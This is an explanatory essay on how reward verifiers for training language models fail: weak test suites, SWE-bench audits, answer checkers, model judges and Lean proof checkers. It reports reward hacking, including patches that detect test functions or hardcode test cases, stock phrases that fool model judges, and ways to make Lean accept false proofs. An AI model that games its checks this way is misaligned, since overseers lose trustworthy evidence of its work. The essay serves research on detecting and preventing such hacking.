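Line coverage is easy to compute, but it is a weak indicator of how well tests find faults. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites a study by Inozemtseva and Holmes in which coverage and fault detection were not strongly correlated once the researchers controlled for the number of tests. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), tests written by language models had line coverage close to 100%, but their mutation scores varied, and the correlation between the two measures was only 0.11. Longer test suites tended to have lower mutation scores.

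Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, used real bugs instead of mutants. They had 11 language models write tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs. Among suites by the same model, the correlation between coverage and the share of bugs detected was typically below 0.2. Coverage was more informative for comparing suites by different models if the tests were written from a correct version of the code, but it was unreliable if that code might be wrong.

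Reference solutions are sometimes wrong. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) reports defects in 18 of the 164 reference solutions in HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python tasks. One function for validating dates rejected 31 December 1999 because it was missing a pair of brackets, and none of the benchmark's tests caught the error.

Liu and colleagues corrected the solutions and increased the average number of tests per task from 9.6 to 764. The share of tasks that GPT-4 solved fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. The original tests had accepted, for example, a ChatGPT program that should have returned a sorted list. It sorted the list and then converted it to a set, which does not preserve order.

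They then looked for much smaller suites that would work nearly as well. Adding just enough tests to match the large suite's branch coverage lowered GPT-4's score only to 86.0%. Adding enough to catch the same mutants as the large suite lowered it to 82.9%. Choosing tests that rejected wrong programs written by other language models worked best. With about 14 tests per task, this lowered the score to 78.7%, four-fifths of the drop produced by the full suite. For several weaker models, mutants did no better than branch coverage, while choosing tests with real wrong programs still worked best. This makes sense if language models tend to make the same mistakes as each other, and those mistakes need not resemble changing a single operator.

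### Finding wrong patches in real suites

MBPP, the set of short Python problems from the noise experiments, has about three tests per task, and its extended version, MBPP+, has about 105. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, 15.3% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. A coding model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote the programs before it had any reinforcement learning on these tasks.

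Changes to a large codebase are harder to test. Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified asks for a patch (a set of edits) that resolves an issue reported in an open-source Python project. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, a patch passes if the tests that failed because of the issue now pass and the tests of unrelated behaviour still pass. The reference solution is the patch that the project's developers accepted.

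Auditors look for wrong patches through differential testing, which runs two programs on the same new inputs and compares the results. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) introduced PatchDiff, a tool that automatically generates tests on which a model's patch and the reference patch behave differently. It also found that SWE-bench's validation ran only the test files that the developers' change had modified, which inflated scores.

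*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) used differential testing to measure how many tasks are hackable. Rajan gave an attacker, a language model, the issue, the tests that the patch had to make pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, and asked it for up to three patches that would pass without solving the issue. Rajan then compared each passing patch with the reference, first as text and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs written by another model. A task counted as hackable if at least one passing patch behaved differently from the reference. The audit covered 49 tasks, all from two of the benchmark's 12 projects, and used two of Anthropic's Claude models as attackers.

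| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch | Tasks where a passing patch behaves differently | Tasks where it differs on an input stated in the issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 28.6% | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 65.3% | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5 without the reference, average of three runs | 49.0% | 32.0% | 10.2% |

A patch that passes the tests may be a correct fix, even when the attacker was trying to cheat. When Sonnet 5.5 could not see the reference, 28 of its 91 passing patches were the reference fix, and it described one of them as a "minimal true fix". If a bug needs only a small change, fixing it may be the easiest way to pass. The model may also have remembered some fixes from its training data.

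The confirmed exploits included a patch for the astronomy library astropy that behaved differently when it detected that either of two test functions had called it. Another patch, for the web framework Django, applied security settings only to the exact file names in the test.

Both attackers faced the same tests, so the rise from 22.4% to 57.8% reflects the stronger attacker. A hackability rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the attacking model is named. The rate also does not predict how often a policy would cheat, because the attacker was told to cheat and saw tests that SWE-bench normally hides.

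Repairing a benchmark does not necessarily close the gaps in its tests. Engineers spent 404 hours on SWE-bench Pro V2, a revised set of harder tasks, and Rajan still found exploits for 23 of the 100 tasks sampled. One patch was supposed to rewrite database queries in general but only contained a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

### Wrong fixes in training data

Rajan also checked patches that developers had already used for training. The SWE-smith project released 5,016 recorded attempts used to fine-tune a coding agent, SWE-agent-LM-32B, each kept because its patch passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 patches whose text differed from the reference. Of these, 60.7% behaved differently from the reference on some input, and 19.4% did so on a case described in the issue.

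Most of those differences were not errors. A reviewing model judged 60 patches wrong, or 6.9% of the 873. It dismissed 91 as harmless differences in matters such as ordering and formatting, and left 18 undecided. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 and called another 32 patches wrong. At least one model called 92 patches wrong, or 10.5%, though no person labelled any of them.

One wrong fix recognised the random seeds in the tests and returned answers from a table. Others look more like careless work, such as one that left a login service without its signature checks. The same procedure found that 5.4% of fixes were wrong in training data from R2E-Gym, another collection of coding tasks, and 2.3% in NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces.

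In all three datasets, the tests were used to select finished attempts for a model to imitate. The rates therefore measure how often wrong attempts pass a filter, and they could be higher after thousands of steps of optimising a policy against the same tests.

### When a difference is an error

Differential testing can penalise correct work because a reference solution settles details that the task leaves open, such as the wording of an error message. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, note that only 28.6% of the differing patches reviewed in the PatchDiff study were confirmed to be wrong, and most of the others could not be judged either way.

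Yao and colleagues therefore require a "witness test" before they reject a passing patch. The test must check something that the task asks for, and the reference must pass it while the patch fails. One agent writes the test, and another judges from the task description alone whether the test is fair. The first agent finds suspicious code by looking for branches of the patch that the official tests never run, since those tests cannot have checked them. Even full branch coverage doesn't show that code is right.

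An audit of 4,487 passing runs by leading models on five benchmarks rejected 34.4% of them. The rejection rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on the original SWE-bench Pro, and 43.5% on DeepSWE, whose tests were written from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of inherited ones. One DeepSWE task required compressed output smaller than a baseline. A patch cut off the end of the compressed data, which made the file unreadable, but it passed because the test compared only the lengths.

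Tests written before anyone had seen the submissions caught few of these errors. Yao and colleagues ran an earlier method, SWE-ABS, which strengthens a test suite in advance, partly with mutants of the reference patch. On three of the benchmarks, it rejected only 9.9% of the runs that their audit had rejected. As with HumanEval, the most useful tests came from looking at programs that models had written.

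The 43.5% figure for DeepSWE is hard to reconcile with Rajan's audit, which confirmed only 12 wrong patches among 1,344 that passed, or 0.9%. The two audits covered different runs and used different models, but they may have found similar numbers of discrepancies. In Rajan's sample, 542 patches (40%) differed from the reference on a requirement stated in the instructions. Two models agreed that 47 of these were wrong, and a stricter review confirmed 12, dismissed 20 and left 15 undecided. Much of the disagreement between the audits therefore seems to be about which differences count as errors. Models made the final judgements in both audits, so a careful human review of a few hundred of these patches would be valuable.

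### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also be too strict. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), software engineers reviewed 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of these problems. OpenAI selected problems that were hard for its model, so this rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if all the other problems were sound, about 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems would be flawed.

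In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of one specific implementation. For example, the tests for the code checker pylint imported a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so many valid solutions failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description did not mention. For example, a patch for the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three issues, and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one.

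A policy can pass such tests by remembering the original patch, but not through skill alone. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description didn't explicitly mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. If these tests were used as a reward, their false negatives would slow learning by rejecting sound solutions, and the tests would also reinforce recall and lucky guesses.

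OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, mostly because of strict tests or unclear prompts. Human reviewers named low-coverage tests as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while OpenAI's agent-based review put the figure at 4.1%. These are shares of tasks, whereas the 29.2% from Yao and colleagues is a share of passing runs, so the figures are not directly comparable. OpenAI also examined in depth only the 286 tasks that an initial filter had flagged. Still, reading a test suite probably reveals fewer gaps than running new tests on the programs it has accepted.

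### Training with three tests or a hundred

Audits show which wrong programs earn a reward, but not how much training on that reward hurts the policy. Chuyifei Zhang tested this in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, after preregistering the main hypotheses and criteria. Both arms of the experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on the same 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps, with five random seeds each. Only the reward differed. The leaky arm used the original tests, about 3 per task, and the hardened arm used the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per task. Zhang then scored both arms on 292 other tasks with the extended tests.

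The leaky arm earned 8.37 percentage points more reward than the hardened arm during training, but on the held-out tasks the hardened arm finished only 0.20 points ahead, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Zhang had decided in advance to accept a gap below 1.5 points, and the result met that criterion.

Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and classed 47.57% of them as definitely wrong. The rest included correct programs that a faulty extra test rejected, programs tested on invalid inputs, and programs that ran out of time. Zhang first estimated 68.84% and lowered the figure after finding more faults in the extended tests. A larger test suite is therefore still an imperfect check of correctness, and counting every rejected program as wrong would have roughly doubled the estimate.

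An audit that took little compute predicted, before training, which tasks would reward wrong programs. For each task, Zhang drew 16 programs from the untrained model and calculated what share of those passing the original tests failed the extra ones. Across 216 tasks, this share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives among rewarded programs during training. On tasks that the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others. The rank correlation was 0.81 for a DeepSeek coding model with 1.3 billion parameters and 0.70 for a Llama model with 1 billion.

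The audit needs a stronger set of tests to compare against, and it is better at ranking tasks by how much they leak than at showing that a task has no leaks. Programs generated during training later exposed leaks in 74 tasks that had looked clean in the audit. Across these tasks, the audit had checked a median of 14 passing programs per task. Finding no false positives among 14 programs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 19%. Repairing the tests for the 18 leakiest tasks would still have removed about half of the false positives.

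### Why the leak did little harm

The policy did not appear to learn a general way of exploiting the tests. False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change within the margin of error. On most of the tasks with persistent leaks, the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. On the task with the most wrong programs, all 55 were different. Zhang concludes that the tests selected mistakes the model already made and did not teach it new ones.

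As with wrong answer keys, the policy had no single faulty behavior to learn, because a bug that passes the tests for one task usually earns no reward on the next. Correct programs also kept earning rewards. In about 88% of groups with at least one passing program, at least one of the passing programs also passed the extended tests.

The experiment may also have had little learning to damage, because both arms improved by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP tasks. The permitted gap of 1.5 points was more than half of that gain. An average could hide harm on particular tasks, too. On 47 held-out tasks whose original tests were leaky, the hardened Qwen models finished 1.60 points ahead, but the DeepSeek models showed the opposite pattern, so Zhang treats this result as exploratory.

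Zhang extended training to 800 steps for the DeepSeek and Llama models and found no growth in the share of groups where only false positives passed. The DeepSeek result is fairly strong evidence against growth over that period, but a four-point rise would have gone undetected in the Llama runs about 63% of the time. Both extensions reused the same 250 tasks, and 800 steps is less than a tenth as long as R1-Zero's training.

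Model size is probably the more serious limit. The models were small and wrote programs of at most 640 tokens, and the wrong programs that passed weak tests mostly contained ordinary mistakes. A stronger policy could find shortcuts that these models never produced, such as the lookup tables and test-detecting patches in Rajan's audits. If one of those shortcuts worked across many tasks, training could reinforce it as a general strategy, and the small gap on MBPP gives little reason to expect a small gap in that case.

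## Answer checkers and model judges

Weak test suites mostly err by accepting wrong programs, while programs that check mathematical answers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Developers have tried to reduce these wrongful rejections by letting a language model decide whether two answers match, but this can introduce false positives that a policy can learn to trigger.

### How an answer checker works

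An answer checker first extracts the final answer from the response, usually by looking for the LaTeX command \boxed, which models put around it. It then normalises the answer by removing differences that should not matter, such as extra spaces. Finally, it compares the result with the reference answer as text, as a number within some tolerance, or as an algebraic expression.

Suppose the reference answer is 1/2 and the policy answers 0.5. If the policy doesn't put its answer in the expected box, the checker may fail to extract it. If the policy adds a full stop and the normaliser doesn't remove it, the checker may fail to parse the answer as a number. Even without these errors, the checker accepts "0.5" only if it works out the value of 1/2.

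Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured false negatives in answer checkers by rewriting 4,990 reference answers. The rewrites cannot change an answer's meaning, so any rejection is a false negative and nobody has to judge it. Xin tested four configurations of common checkers and scored each one only on the formats it is supposed to handle.

| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Inputs that got a verdict |
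|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from DeepSeek's mathematics models | 95.2% | 100% |
| Cascade of text, numeric and algebraic comparison | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 100% |

The last two rows are two settings of the same Hugging Face library, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in the default setting, and both settings rejected a correct fraction if a full stop followed it. The text normaliser did worse on fractions and decimals, rejecting 25.4% of those rewrites. The cascade accepted every equivalent rewrite it could read but returned no verdict on the rest. If the training program gives those rollouts no reward, they become false negatives too.

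These percentages measure how fragile the checkers are, and a policy may produce the formats that are difficult for them much less often than Xin's rules did. About 40% of the reference answers were also synthetic. On the non-synthetic answers, the range narrows to 57.5% to 88.3%, and the top two checkers switch ranks.

Xin also found a false positive in the cascade. Its numeric step accepts an answer if

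|answer − reference| ≤ 0.0001 × |reference|

For a reference of 9,000, the permitted error is 0.9, so 9,001 fails. For 10,000 it is 1, so 10,001 passes. The cascade rejected every off-by-one answer it judged when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one when it was 10,000 or more. Its overall error rate on these answers was 16.0%, which depends only on how many of the references were that large. A policy has to solve most of a problem to get this close, so the flaw probably wouldn't cause a collapse. But off-by-one mistakes are common in counting problems, where a policy could keep making them without losing reward.

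### How many correct answers rule checkers miss

Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct. Recall is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts. In the earlier notation, recall is 1 − *b* and precision is 1 − *q*, where *q* is the hacked share.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three rule-based checkers on a strong reasoning model's answers to questions from four mathematics datasets. They compared the checkers' verdicts with those of GPT-4o, which had agreed closely with people on 1,000 examples. Precision was at least 0.99 on every dataset, so almost every answer the checkers accepted was correct. Recall ranged from 0.78 to 0.95, which means they rejected 5% to 22% of correct answers. One of these gave an angle as 45° when the reference answer was π/4. On general science questions, recall was only 0.35 to 0.58.

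High precision on a strong model's answers does not guarantee high precision for a weaker policy. If the policy is right with probability *x*, then

precision = x(1 − b) / (x(1 − b) + (1 − x)a)

With *a* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.1, the checker's precision is 99% on problems the policy solves half the time and 83% on problems it solves 5% of the time.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. Two language models had to agree before a response counted as correct, and a manual review of 200 such cases found one mistake. The most common cause of these wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and notation. The 38.5% is a share of rejected responses, whereas the false-negative rate, *b*, is the share of correct responses that the checker rejects. Suppose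 a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, and the checker rejects 125 of the correct answers along with all 200 wrong ones. Then 38.5% of the rejected answers are correct, but *b* is only 15.6%.

The checker's errors still removed a considerable amount of training signal. Xu and colleagues trained on difficult problems with eight rollouts each. Early in training, the checker marked no rollout correct for about 50% of prompts, while the language models marked none correct for only 35%. For roughly one prompt in seven, GRPO therefore had nothing to learn from even though the policy had solved the problem.

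### Better scores on a fixed set, worse rewards in training

One way to recover correct answers that a rule-based checker misses is to send its rejections to a language model. This hybrid accepts a response if either the checker or the model accepts it. Suppose the checker accepts no wrong answers but misses 14% of correct ones, and the model recovers 60% of the missed answers but accepts 2% of the wrong ones. The false-negative rate falls from 14% to 5.6%, and J rises from 0.86 to 0.924. But the false-positive rate rises from zero to 2%, and it can grow during training if the model's errors are systematic.

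Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with different models added to Math-Verify. Adding an off-the-shelf reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters raised the best average score on six benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3 and increased training time by 25.7%. After they fine-tuned the small model on about 20,000 judgements that matched GPT-4o's, its recall on responses that Math-Verify had rejected rose from 0.49 to 0.62, and its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73.

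The fine-tuned model was a worse reward. At each checkpoint, Huang and colleagues compared the training reward with an oracle reward from GPT-4o, a trusted but more expensive judge. The two stayed close for about 450 iterations. Then the training reward surged, and the oracle reward later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or a long string of gibberish. The policy's best checkpoint averaged 55.6, barely above the 55.0 with Math-Verify alone.

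The same thing happened after about 400 steps on a second set of mathematics problems and after about 200 steps on a general science dataset. In the science run, the trained policy scored 35.9% on a benchmark of graduate-level questions, compared with 36.4% before training and 41.4% when trained with Math-Verify as the reward.

Fine-tuning on ordinary answers teaches a verifier to judge answers like those in its training set, but a policy under optimisation soon produces other kinds. This seems the most likely reason why accuracy on the fixed set was such a poor guide. The harm was not inevitable, however. Training with general-verifier, another fine-tuned model that also writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, raised the average on the second mathematics dataset from 58.7 to 60.6, and Huang and colleagues saw no hacking in that run.

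### Judges that accept responses with no answer

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested model judges on responses that contain no answer. Some were only blank space or punctuation, and others were stock phrases that announce a solution without giving one. Each judge received the question and the reference answer, and only had to check whether the response matched. The table gives false-positive rates for ten such responses on five sets of questions.

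| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not hold for current judges. The contrast between these rates and the judges' accuracy on normal responses is more likely to last. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders on normal responses almost as well as GPT-4o did, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.88 compared with 0.90, so testing only on normal responses would not have revealed the problem.

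Zhao and colleagues discovered the flaw when a training run collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge and a KL penalty, and responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When they later gave the policy 5,000 new questions, 94.26% of its responses were the same stock phrase. The judge approved about 90% of the responses. This collapse was easy to see because response length fell sharply while divergence from the starting policy surged. An exploit that produced long, plausible solutions would not show up in those measurements.

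Gupta and Joshi report that in *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2026), 5 of 10 runs on competition mathematics collapsed, mostly to empty outputs and within about 170 steps. The other half did not collapse, which suggests that whether the policy finds the flaw early depends partly on chance.

Larger judges did not reliably give fewer false positives. In the Qwen family, the smallest model had the lowest false-positive rate but was a poor judge in other respects. Among the rest, the rate was lowest at 7 to 14 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of with the response. Removing the question from the prompt lowered Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate, which supports this explanation. The rate fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school mathematics, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on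 a set of general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question to tell whether two answers mean the same thing.

The prompt may also explain why the two studies conflict. In the probes that Huang and colleagues report in most detail, tricks such as gibberish and empty symbols fooled Qwen2.5-72B at most 1.3% of the time. Their standard prompt for general-purpose judges left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsense. A false-positive rate therefore applies only to the combination of judge and prompt that was tested, and changing the prompt calls for a new test.

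Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts did not reliably reduce false positives. It lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Majority voting removes random errors, but not errors that the same model repeats in most of its verdicts.

### Scoring the steps and adding more judges

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. In principle this catches a right answer reached through bad reasoning, and it gives the policy more detailed feedback. But the model may respond to how a step looks rather than whether it is valid. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment from *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), which trained a policy with GRPO against such a model. When the researchers rephrased the policy's responses, 43% of the gain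 in reward disappeared. Rephrasing should not change whether an argument is valid, so much of the apparent progress was in style. One process reward model had resisted attacks that used its gradients to search for weaknesses, but policies later hacked it.

Performance can fall sharply when a process reward model's scores decide the whole reward. According to Gupta and Joshi, a model with 1.5 billion parameters in *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) fell from 71.11% to 31.16% on grade-school mathematics. *VeriGate* avoided this reward hacking by using the process reward model only for groups in which every rollout had failed. Those groups would otherwise provide no learning signal, and in all other groups the policy could gain nothing by exploiting the process reward model's scores.

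Adding different judges to a panel helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose nine judges each accept 15% of wrong answers. A majority vote accepts only about 0.6% of wrong answers if the judges' errors are independent, but still 15% if they all make the same errors. According to Gupta and Joshi, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine leading models carried about as much information as two independent judges.

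A standard formula from survey statistics shows why adding judges soon stops helping. If every pair of judges' errors has correlation ρ, then

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine judges are equivalent to two independent ones when the correlation between them, ρ, is about 0.44, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2.3. Training could make this worse, because a policy rewarded by majority vote gains only by exploiting flaws that most of the judges share. Weighting the votes to account for correlation closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting in one study and did better in another, but neither study tested its method as a training reward.

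### What the remedies gain

The remedy that takes the least compute is a small second model that rechecks only the answers a rule-based checker rejects. Xu and colleagues built one, TinyV, by fine-tuning a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 159,000 labelled answers, half of them correct. TinyV classifies each answer without written reasoning, and using it added 6% to training time. Average scores on four benchmarks rose from 51.82% to 54.46% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.17% to 59.97% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

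For Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all of that gain came from one benchmark, a set of 250 problems chosen because their answers are hard to check. Its score on that set rose from 58.64% to 68.68%, while the average gain on the other three benchmarks was about 0.2 points. Xu and colleagues graded those three with the original rule-based checker, which may have rejected some correct answers in new formats. They had also selected training problems on which that checker was known to fail, so the gain would probably be smaller with a typical dataset. They did not report TinyV's own false-positive rate, which matters most for long training.

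Discriminative verifiers return a verdict directly, while generative ones write an explanation first. Huang and colleagues argue that the explanation gives an attacker more to manipulate. In their main probes, none of the tricks fooled the discriminative model xVerify-3B more than 1.1% of the time. When they used it as the second model in training, the gap between training reward and oracle reward never exceeded 0.004, and there was no late collapse through step 550. This is encouraging but comes from a single run. xVerify-3B also had twice as many parameters as the verifier that failed, and different training data, so the direct verdict may not fully explain the result. More accurate verification doesn't always improve the trained policy much. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison in which xVerify was far more accurate than Math-Verify as a classifier but improved the policy by only 0.8 points.

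Developers can also harden a judge by training it on failures they have found. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 0.1% of contentless responses on average and agreed with people as well as before. Most of the drop from the starting model's 12.6% came from the ordinary examples, since a judge trained on those alone accepted 1.1%. The fragments mattered more for the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. Zhao and colleagues did not use the hardened judge to train a policy.

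Li, Wu and Liu tested hardening during training. They searched for short strings that fooled a judge and fine-tuned the judge to reject them, according to Gupta and Joshi. The average number of false positives over ten GRPO runs dropped from 655 to 42, and the hardened judges prevented all eight collapses that had occurred across two datasets. A new search still found strings that the hardened judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. Hardening thus protected against the policies in those runs, but a more persistent search could defeat it.

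### When rejecting correct answers is the safer fault

If a verifier's only errors are false negatives, the average training reward cannot exceed the policy's true success rate, so a reward of 0.9 means that at least 90% of rollouts are correct. False positives remove this guarantee. Zhao and colleagues found that a policy can earn a reward of 0.9 without ever answering a question. This is the best argument for strict rules, and a precision of 0.99 comes close to the ideal of no false positives.

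The floor does not guarantee that correctness rises steadily. A policy that is right 80% of the time but writes half its correct answers in a rejected format gets an average reward of 0.4. If it becomes right only 50% of the time but always uses an accepted format, it gets 0.5. Training may therefore favour accepted formats over correct answers for a while, although the reward cannot keep rising for long unless correctness rises too.

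False negatives are most expensive on hard problems. If each rollout is correct with probability *x*, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one accepted correct answer is

1 − (1 − x(1 − b))⁸

For *x* = 0.05, this is 34% with a perfect verifier, 18% when *b* is 0.5 and 4% when *b* is 0.9. The policy may then never learn a skill it was already beginning to show. Rejections that cover a whole domain have the same effect in that domain, which Gupta and Joshi describe as a plateau. Leaving out hard-to-check problems doesn't solve this. In the TinyV experiments, Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.01% on the hard-to-check benchmark after training on easily checked problems, and 58.64% after training on harder-to-check ones with the same rule-based checker. The two training sets differed in other ways, so how easy the problems were to check may not explain the whole gap.

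False negatives also increase the incentive to exploit a false positive, because they lower the average reward for honest answers. Suppose honest answers are right 60% of the time and some trigger always gets the full reward of 1. If the checker rejects half of the correct answers, the average reward for honest answers falls from 0.6 to 0.3, so the trigger's advantage rises from 0.4 to 0.7. A hybrid verifier can have both problems if its rules reject correct answers over small formatting differences and its second model is easily tricked into accepting wrong ones. Repairing the rules first, for instance by stripping trailing full stops, recovers correct answers without adding a model judge that the policy could exploit.

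## Proof checkers: how far formal soundness reaches

Proof checkers come closer than any other verifier to never accepting a wrong answer. If the checker works correctly, a policy can't earn a reward for an invalid proof, however widely it searches. In 2026, however, people working with AI models found several ways to make Lean's checker accept false statements.

### What a proof checker guarantees

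A formal proof spells out an argument down to the foundations of mathematics, so that a computer can check all of it (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Programs for writing and checking such proofs are called proof assistants. Lean is the most popular among mathematicians, and others include Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq).

Lean is based on type theory, in which every expression has a type. The number 3, for example, has the type "natural number". A mathematical statement is also a type, and a proof of it is an expression of that type, known as a proof term. A proof of "if P, then P" is a function that takes a proof of P and returns it unchanged. A small program called the kernel works out the type of this function, finds that it matches the statement, and accepts the proof. The kernel would reject the same function as a proof of "if P, then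 Q", because the function returns a proof of P.

People and models rarely write proof terms directly. They write tactics, which are commands such as "simplify this expression", and a front end called the elaborator turns them into a proof term. The elaborator is large and has bugs, but a bad term should do no harm if the kernel rejects it.

This design works well as a reward. A proof can cover every input to a leap-year function, while tests check only a few chosen years. Style doesn't affect the kernel's result, so the stock phrases that got undeserved reward from model judges have no effect. The kernel can also check proofs that nobody would have time to read. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took people about 20 work-years and runs to about 500,000 lines. Anthropic's AI-written formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11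 days and runs to 13 million lines.

One flaw in a proof checker can be enough to prove everything. Lean has a statement called False, which should have no proof, and the rules of logic turn a proof of False into a proof of any other statement. A proof of False would therefore earn the full reward on every theorem, whereas weak unit tests did little harm in Zhang's experiment partly because a bug that passed on one task earned nothing on the next.

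### What has to be trusted

The trusted base of a proof assistant is everything that must work correctly for its verdict to be right.

| Trusted part | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Logic | The rules themselves permit a contradiction |
| Axioms | The proof assumes something that makes the theorem trivial |
| Kernel | A programming mistake lets a bad step through |
| Compiler and runtime | A memory or arithmetic error changes the kernel's answer |
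| Process that loads the file | Code in the submission corrupts the kernel's data |
| Statement | The formal statement differs from the intended theorem |

Lean's logic is probably its least worrying part. *Lean4Lean* (2024) notes that Mario Carneiro proved the logic consistent relative to an extension of standard set theory. Ordinary Lean proofs use three standard axioms, including the axiom of choice. An author can leave a gap in a proof with the placeholder "sorry", which Lean records as an extra axiom. A simple command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including any added by "sorry".

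Soundness also depends on the runtime, which is easier to overlook. The release notes *Lean 4.33.1* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) describe a 32-bit counter that could overflow on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory. An attacker could have used the resulting memory corruption to prove False. The release also required a newer version of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, because older versions could give wrong results in rare cases.

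Loading a Lean file is risky because the file can contain metaprograms, which run while Lean processes it and can send definitions straight to the kernel. No kernel can determine whether a formal statement means what its author intended.

### Honest users and search

Lean's designers wanted a simple kernel partly because soundness bugs were periodically reported in Coq, whose kernel had many interacting features. According to *Lean4Lean*, nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its entire release history. But Lean 3 users mostly wanted their proofs to be right and had little reason to give the kernel bizarre definitions. Henrik Böving, a developer of one of Lean's checking tools, says everyday Lean "assumes its user is kind and well intended".

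GasStationManager (2025) argued in *A more robust RL pipeline?* that if a flawed proof checker supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, a policy will find and exploit the flaw given enough exploration. The pseudonymous author also develops SafeVerify, a tool for checking untrusted Lean proofs. Breitner (2026), who works on Lean's checkers, is less alarmed in *Riemann con leche*, having seen no AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean by December 2026 unless someone had asked it to.

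These views are compatible, because training can reinforce a flaw even if the model does not intend to cheat. The clearest case is DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which DeepSeek trained to write Lean proofs. Niels Voss recounts the case in Rute's *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (2025), an online discussion among Lean users. In April 2025, Wang Jingting noticed that some proofs published with the model were invalid. They relied on "apply?", a tactic that searches the library for a theorem that would finish the current step. In Lean 4.9.0, when the search failed, the tactic sometimes filled the gap with "sorry" and gave no warning. Lean's developers had apparently fixed this by accident in version 4.13.0, but DeepSeek was still using the older version.

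Listing the axioms would have exposed the gaps. In the discussion with GasStationManager, Jason Rute blamed DeepSeek for trusting Lean's front end too much. The separate kernel checker available at the time also lacked tools for checking axioms and for comparing the theorem before and after. If the front end drops a theorem, the kernel never checks it, even if it reports no errors in the rest of the file.

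One of the invalid proofs concerned a true statement: if the product of *n* non-negative numbers is 1, their sum is at least *n*. An audit that checked only whether the theorem was true would have missed the problem. GasStationManager gave the proof to two language models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and both spotted the unfinished step. But both called another of DeepSeek's proofs invalid, although proof checkers had accepted it. Language models may help select proofs for review, but two examples give little idea of their accuracy.

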